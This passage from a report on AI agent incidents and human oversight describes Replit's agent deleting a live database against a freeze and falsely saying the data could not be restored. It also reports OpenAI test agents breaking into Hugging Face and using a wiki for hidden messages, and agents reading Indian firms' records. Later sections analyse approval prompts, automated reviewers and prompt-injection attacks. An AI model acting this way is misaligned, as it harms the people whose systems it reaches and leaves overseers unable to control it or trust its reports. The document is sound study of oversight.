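When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" because it "panicked". It also told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's beginners' guide described the restore feature and said that it covered databases.

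Lemkin called the agent's false statement about recovery a lie. SaaStr's own account suggests more simply that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and generated a plausible answer. The confession is also weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data. A language model asked to explain a deletion will usually give a reason, whether or not it had anything to do with the command, and "panicked" is what a person might write. The statement about recovery was more dangerous for an overseer than the confession, because someone who believes it may give up on data that is still there. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

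The lasting damage was modest. Lemkin got the data back, and the app was a demonstration, though heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours of work. Yet OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss". A researcher who used such entries to count irreversible failures would wrongly include this incident.

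Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating test databases from live ones. But SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze, and Lemkin reported that the agent broke another freeze two days later.

### Loss of control, or a badly run test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of people losing control of an AI, although the immediate consequences were limited.

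According to the Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel has defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

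Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reply that there is no evidence that anyone was unable to control these agents. OpenAI's managers set the goals and the safeguards, and its staff saw warning signs and let the tests go on. They argue that an investigation that begins with the model's behaviour risks building the company's defence. The US Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, so the choice of words could have practical consequences. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, likewise thinks that calling a model rogue shifts the blame from the company to its product.

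Much of this disagreement comes from using "control" to mean either having the means to stop an agent or actually stopping it in time. By Nguyen and colleagues' account, OpenAI had the means but did not use them in time. That is still a loss of control under the UN panel's definition, because a company that sees warnings and misjudges them cannot *reliably* stop its agents. The incident doesn't show that the agents were unstoppable, since OpenAI eventually shut them down. Blaming the company doesn't make the incident less serious, because other companies can misjudge warnings too.

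People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether to call the agent "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent did what OpenAI asked of it and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody takes it to mean the model had malicious goals. He adds that attacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word because it treats software as a person.

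Another objection is that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to see what the models could do at their best. Renato Marinho, a security researcher cited in Playtech's *Agenții OpenAI au atacat Hugging Face, dar nu s-au răzvrătit*, says that such a test measures the limit of what the models can technically do. This is a good reason not to use it to predict how an invoice agent will behave. But Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that companies have run tests like this for years, and that the models are now powerful enough for a failed test to reach real systems. Developers therefore routinely create conditions that no customer would meet. The loosened safeguards also don't explain why the agents went after a company outside the test as well as they explain how the agents were able to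 do so much.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a comparable failure in its own testing. An agent it was evaluating tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over its maintainer.

### Access that nobody noticed

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, disclosed that agents under evaluation had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations and read business records, some of which contained personal data. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of the organisations had noticed. In every case the AI company found the access in an internal review and reported it, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The agents got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, that a human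 intruder could also have used.

An organisation with no recorded incidents may therefore have had none or may have missed them. The known cases are also a selection, since CERT-In learned of these only because the AI companies reviewed their records and chose to come forward. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that CERT-In's advisory did not name the companies or say how many organisations were involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how thorough the reviews were. Disclosure can also be slow. Techdirt reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages.

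### From cases to rates

One well-documented case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. If the records are good, it can also show how a failure arose and who noticed it. Shapira and colleagues published the full Discord logs, so readers can check each step. Most of the evidence for the Replit incident comes from one customer's posts and screenshots, though Masad confirmed the deletion.

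Individual cases cannot show how often agents fail, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate that. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which an agent could have failed, and the second number is usually missing. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, about 8% more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. As with the earlier rise in the OECD's count of AI incidents, wider use alone could explain the increase, and so could quicker reporting.

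In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, and it is rare to have both numbers. The figure includes only the incidents the review found, and it comes from security tests in which the models were often supposed to break into systems. An invoice agent's rate could be much lower because it has no such task, or higher because it deals with fraudsters, who were absent from those tests.

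These cases also don't show whether people would do better, because nobody had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to trick human assistants with the same mailboxes and powers. A busy human assistant might well have forwarded the email in case 3 without noticing the Social Security number. But in case 8, a human assistant who had just turned away someone posing as Chris would probably have been suspicious when the same name appeared in a private chat.

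### Four causes

Sorting the cases by cause is more informative than counting them, although most have more than one.

| Main cause | Clearest example | What else the harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instruction or situation | A researcher asked Ash to keep an eye on a file, and it started two programs that would have run forever | Freedom to leave programs running |
| Excessive access | Replit's agent deleted live data while building an app | A command that the agent ran against instructions |
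| Deceived agent | Ash obeyed a false Chris | Power to erase its own memory and reassign control |
| Goal pursued past its limits | OpenAI's agents left a test and entered another company's systems | Loosened safeguards and a test environment with gaps |

Anthropic's three incidents belong in the first row. The instruction was clear, but the company said that its models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulated exercise.

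How an incident is classified can depend on evidence that nobody has. Replit's agent may have broken the freeze because it was trying to repair a database that looked empty, which would mean it also pursued a goal past its limits. The only direct evidence about why it broke the freeze is its own confession. Excessive access is easier to establish, because the same command would have destroyed only test data if Replit had already separated the databases.

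Case 1 doesn't fit any row well, because nobody misled Ash about who was asking and the request was plain. Shapira and colleagues argue that agents like these have no dependable way to represent whom they serve and who else their actions affect, so they tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent or spoke last. Obeying the wrong person amounts to a fifth cause, which also explains most of case 2.

Every row involves some form of broad access, which supports the earlier suspicion that many arguments about autonomy are partly about access. Lack of approval is harder to isolate as a cause. Ash asked for approval and got it from someone with no right to give it. Replit's agent was under a written rule to ask first, but nothing made it wait for an answer.

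## How people supervise agents in everyday use

Incident reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how closely people usually watch their agents. The companies that sell agents have records of those sessions, and Anthropic used millions of them in a February 2026 study of how much people let agents do on their own and how that changes with experience.

### What Anthropic could see

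Anthropic had two sources of data. From Claude Code, it could see whole sessions, including what the user approved and when the user interrupted, but nearly all of them were for programming. The other source was its public API, through which thousands of customers run many kinds of agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and judged each one from the instructions and conversation that came with it. If the invoice agent ran on Claude, Anthropic might see a call that pays the paper supplier $4,180, but not that a manager checks all payments on Friday.

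Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude estimate how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes judged that a person was involved when nobody was. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper limits.

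Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides a second set of figures. It announced that an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions, would replace most approval prompts. The table combines the two sets, but the percentages are shares of different things, so they can't be added or subtracted.

| Published | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
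| February | Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by a user's 750th session |
| February | Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| February | API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on the most complex |
| February | All API tool calls with a human in the loop "in some way" | 73% |
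| February | API tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |
| August | Approval prompts that Claude Code users accept | 97% |
| August | Proposed plans that they reject | 39% |
| August | Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

Anthropic uses "human in the loop" more loosely than usual, so it can include someone who is steering the conversation but doesn't have to approve anything. Anthropic offers two explanations for the drop from 87% to 67%: approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

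The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks. It amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and the averages don't show whether a person was involved in those. A job also takes many calls. If the invoice agent makes 20 calls per invoice and only the payment is irreversible, just 5% of its calls are irreversible, but every invoice includes one.

### Turn duration and the "deployment overhang"

Anthropic also measured turn duration, which is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users joined.

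Anthropic concludes from this that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly rather than jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users' growing trust also contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

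The comparison with METR is the weakest evidence for an overhang, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's horizon measures how long tasks take humans, so if an agent does five hours of human work in 42 minutes, there is no gap. People also have good reason not to hand over tasks that an agent completes only half the time. The staff figures are better evidence, but the models improved during those months, which could explain both the successes and the drop in interventions. An overhang is plausible for some tasks, but these figures can't show how large it is or how often an agent given more freedom would do serious damage.

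Later data suggest that people are delegating more even though turns have hardly lengthened. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who chose to publish their logs. Up to September 2026, the median Claude Code turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that people give to Codex. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

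### Why 97% approval proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93%. But most prompts are for routine commands, nearly all of which a careful reviewer would also approve.

Automated reviewers, which assess every request they receive and don't get bored, have similar approval rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the Codex actions that reach it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer at Cursor, which makes programming software, blocks around 4%. The two products send different kinds of request for review, so the rates don't show which reviewer is stricter.

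How well people supervise an agent depends on which requests they refuse. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and two users each approve 97%. The user who refuses the dangerous request and two harmless ones catches every danger, while the user who refuses three at random catches 3% of them on average.

The 97% also covers only the prompts that still appear. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had done the same in Codex. People who keep prompts switched on may well be more cautious, so their approval rates could make supervision look better than it is.

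Some of the 25% of sessions that start with the prompts bypassed may run in a sandbox or with the user watching every step, so bypassing the prompts doesn't prove neglect either.

### Selective supervision or none

In a February publication, Anthropic argued that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and that regulators shouldn't require approval for every action. In an August publication, it argued that people approve actions out of habit, and that an automated reviewer should take over. Both explanations can be true, since a user can approve actions out of habit and still follow the work. Both also suit Anthropic, because its product is more useful when it stops less often.

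The main evidence for selective supervision is that experienced users interrupt more. But Anthropic notes that these users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

Counting interruptions also misses the times a user stops the agent by refusing an action. Someone who approves each action can refuse, and so has less need to interrupt. Suppose a user interrupts 5% of turns. Each turn also brings four approval prompts, and the user refuses 3% of them, independently of one another. About 11% of turns would then include a refusal. If that user switches to automatic approval and starts interrupting 9% of turns, the interruption rate nearly doubles, but the user stops the agent less often than before.

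People often interrupt agents to correct or redirect their work. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found similar reasons in a survey of 203 developers. 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

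People seem most attentive when reviewing plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of requests for single actions, and someone who rejects a plan has usually read at least some of it. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interrupted turns broke off just as the agent presented a finished plan, although that step made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do and leave Claude most decisions about how to do it. But people can still miss a bad step in a good plan. The clerk, for example, could approve a plan to pay this week's invoices without seeing that one of them gives a new bank account.

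*SWE-chat* also offers some support for the selective reading. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and they did so about as often when it wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the work. They interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, less often than Anthropic's experienced users did. The sample probably makes both users and agents look better than they are, because it consists of people willing to publish their logs and misses sessions whose results they threw away.

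Wu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the idea that people who grant agents more autonomy supervise them more selectively. If they did, they might be expected to look harder at the remaining requests or add other safeguards. But in 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and autonomy was not linked to the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully weren't much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest.

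*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

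Together, the figures suggest that experienced users supervise selectively, but mostly by checking whether the work is going in the right direction. This is a reasonable way to get good software, but it protects much less against a single dangerous command in a task that is otherwise going well.

Users also can't count on the agent to alert them to problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two studies may have counted questions differently, and their users differ, so it isn't clear which result is closer to normal use.

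### What would settle it

Logs record clicks but not whether the user was paying attention, so a turn without an interruption looks the same whether the user followed every step and was satisfied or was away from the screen. Watching agents is also getting harder. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who hand routine checks to other agents and handle only certain points themselves.

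Companies could use records they may already hold to compare how often users interrupt before risky actions and before harmless ones, looking only at sessions with automatic approval. Users who supervise selectively should interrupt far more often before the risky ones. Where agents still ask for approval, companies could measure whether people take longer to answer a request to delete a database than one to list files. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether developers who watch and interrupt pay less attention to prompts, and whether attention falls as the number of prompts in a session increases. Any such study would have to follow the same people over time and account for the change of default in August 2026, since which automatic approval in Claude Code has often been the company's choice rather than the user's.

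These findings probably describe mostly programmers. Software accounted for nearly half of the API calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Stepping in late can work for programmers, but it works less well for a clerk whose agent makes payments. There may soon be many such users, because Codex use is growing fastest among people who aren't developers.

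Even with better logs, nobody would know how many of the approved commands were dangerous, so nobody could calculate what share of dangerous commands people caught. Measuring that share requires planting dangerous commands on purpose, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

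## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch dangerous actions

Psychologists had reason to expect poor results from such a test long before companies sold AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants and aircraft in which machines did the routine work and a human operator stood by for anything unusual. As the machines improve, operators get less practice and lose skill. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

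The clerk who supervises the invoice agent would have the same problem. After a year in which the agent has paid nearly every invoice correctly, the clerk has handled few of them and may no longer remember what the paper supplier's invoices normally look like, and the clerk's successor will never have known. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about automated plants, whose operators had learned the work by hand and were relying on skills that the next generation would have no chance to learn.

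Operators also need to know what is currently happening. Later researchers called this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A programmer has no such preparation when deciding whether to approve one Claude Code command in the middle of an hour's work they haven't followed.

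Constant watching doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

Bainbridge argued from earlier research and did not run an experiment. The paper also concerns operators who watch dials, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the user and requires an answer. Later experiments covered both machines that give wrong advice and machines that give none.

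### Automation bias and complacency

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a classic experiment on this bias. Eighty students each spent over an hour at a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, was not always right.

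The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). On another six occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). All but one followed it at least once. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

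The aid still improved students' performance overall, with those who had it handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for the others. But, as with the invoice agent and the clerk, a better average could hide a rare disaster if the six unannounced events were the ones that crash the aircraft.

Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of false recommendations students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

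Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today (2000) reports that in simulated flights, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied how people get used to automation that usually works. Twenty-four adults steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software watched four meters and corrected most of the faults. The participants had to catch the rest. For one group, the software caught a constant share of the faults, either 56% or 88%. For the other, the share alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The group with the alternating software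 was soon catching over 80% of the faults that the software missed. The group with the constant software did much worse, and whether the share was 56% or 88% made no significant difference. When the researchers turned the software off, this group improved but never caught up with the other.

In the later journal version, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes, but was absent when watching the meters was the participants' only task. Complacency therefore appeared in these experiments only when the automation was steady and participants had other work to do. Both conditions apply to a programmer who answers approval prompts between other jobs.

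### One dangerous command among the prompts

In the largest experiment of this kind on an AI agent, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

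Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
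| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used both the tester and the automated reviewer and let either one block a command, they would stop 943 commands (89.6%) and miss 110. The tester would catch only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer misses, while the automated reviewer would catch 800 of the 910 that the tester misses.

The testers were less likely to catch dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only six of the 116 it allowed (5.2%), probably because those were less obviously dangerous and so harder for people to catch too. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. A company that assumed this and multiplied the two miss rates would expect 100 commands to get past both, but 110 did.

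Refusals also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue and with the earlier work on complacency. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start, which would explain part of the drop without fatigue.

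### Routine clicking and careful review

The testers had little reason to be careful. They were working on a project that was not theirs, in an environment set up for the study, and might have concluded that no command could do much harm there. People probably check a command more carefully when it could delete their own company's database, but how much more carefully is unknown.

On the other hand, the danger in the test was easier to see than many real dangers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A careful reader would refuse an obviously destructive command but might approve the script, so a test with hidden dangers could produce a rate lower than 13.6%.

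Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands but also blocked every harmless one. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers behaved similarly, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a typical one. That suggests some testers were reading the commands, but far too few to make approval a dependable safeguard. The nearest figure for the automated reviewer comes from Gusto, a company that uses it. About 10% of sessions there include at least one refusal, though some of those refusals will have been correct.

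Anthropic's 89% also depends on which commands were tested. The reviewer at first missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research wrote to find its weaknesses, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that automated reviewers, including Claude Code's, stop a much smaller share of harmful actions on other test sets.

So the 13.6% is reasonable evidence about hired testers clicking through prompts on someone else's project, but it doesn't measure how well a specialist can examine one risky change to a system they know and will have to repair.

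### Skilled reviewers

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested more skilled reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me*, giving 36 people who knew at least basic Python six programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks did not reveal. In two others, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

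The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes (39%). The rate rose with self-rated skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although the last group had only seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants who found a mistake had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, nearly twice as long as those who missed one.

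Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that their code was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants handed in faulty code and rated their confidence in it, they gave it a 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked reviewers to flag work they were unsure about would have seen few of these cases.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and only six people contributed to the second figure. But if the extra care does fade after one uneventful task, it would be little use to someone who approves hundreds of actions a day.

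*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

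Expertise clearly helps, but it falls far short of removing the problem. When given a wrong suggestion, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the answer right. Neither experiment involved a destructive command, and both asked people to judge finished work or a picture, which may be harder than spotting a request to delete a database. In Anthropic's figures, an expert who caught half of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed would raise the combined total from 943 to 995, or 94%. No experiment has tested whether experts can do that.

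### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual and automated approval outside the laboratory. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7 for severity.

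In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done harm of at least that severity without an explicit request, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison concerns real projects with something at stake. But both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 manual and 10,000 automated sessions, and 12 in each group contain serious harm that nobody requested, all of which get flagged. If the systems flag 190 manual sessions and 500 automated ones in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two arrangements are equally safe. Automated sessions could be flagged more often if they run longer and so contain more that can trigger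 a flag. Publishing the number of sessions of each kind, flagged and unflagged, would show whether different flagging rates explain the gap.

Users also chose their own settings. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake would be serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison could instead be biased against automated review if the people who chose it gave their agents longer and more ambitious jobs.

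A third difficulty is deciding whether the user requested an action. A programmer may see a prompt to delete some old records and approve it without ever having typed such a request. If the grading model treated the deletion as unrequested harm, it would count as a failure of manual approval even though the user had knowingly allowed it. The comparison therefore provides modest support for automated review, and is weaker evidence than the experiment, where every tester and the automated reviewer faced the same commands.

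### Automated review becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The evidence behind the change concerns Claude Code, so it may not apply to, for example, a clerk who handles invoices in a Claude app and runs few shell commands.

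When the automated reviewer blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. This resembles the problem Bainbridge described, because the user takes over only in sessions that have gone badly, with less recent practice and little idea of what the agent has been doing. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

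The programmer Simon Willison accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He was concerned that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, but he was more worried about prompt injection.

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models with the automated reviewer on. But with approval checks bypassed and no reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the result is much stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer made a bigger difference in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% with the reviewer. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker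 who could practise against the current ones might do better.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that he thought no automated reviewer could stop. A software package from a stranger might include instructions to download files with a particular tool before running the tests. The request looks ordinary, but the tool is malicious and sends the user's data elsewhere. A human reviewer would probably approve it too. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do damage, which would help whether a person or an automated system reviews their actions.

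### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

Anthropic responds to people's inattention by asking them to review fewer actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the inattention comes from how companies build and use agents. The earlier case for banning fully autonomous agents, which Mitchell and Ghosh co-wrote, relied on people keeping some control over all other agents. The new paper examines whether people can keep that control.

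They think current agents make this very difficult. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The plans, tool calls and written reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them, and deciding properly on each prompt would require knowing what the agent has done so far and what it will do next. People therefore take shortcuts. For example, some experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code must be right if it passes the tests.

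Their central claim goes further: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Long use of AI, they argue, wears down the critical thinking and expert knowledge that supervision needs, and people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire them. The damage could then spread to the agents themselves:

1. Tired users approve plans that merely look good.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes and trains the next model on them.
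3. The next model produces plans that sound more confident and are easier to skim.
4. Users check these even less carefully.

The strongest evidence is for loss of attention within a session. Experiments in flight simulators found it decades ago, and Anthropic's testers probably lost attention too. For a lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early studies of chatbots. In one of those studies, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. None of this shows that supervising agents for a year makes someone worse at it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents did no worse than others, which is slight evidence against such a decline, although people who use agents often may have been better programmers to begin with.

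Some field data fit the claim. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient about all code.

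Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing but justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers would find fewer faults. The study's four main agents all received updates that year, and the data don't include a direct measure of their code's quality.

The training loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential one. Parts of it are supported by evidence that developers commonly train models on human feedback and that people tend to prefer models that flatter them. But nobody has measured an agent becoming harder to supervise because its developer trained it on careless approvals. The loop also requires users to approve plans because they read smoothly. A user who approves everything rewards good and bad plans equally, which makes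 the approvals useless for training but doesn't push the model towards slick plans.

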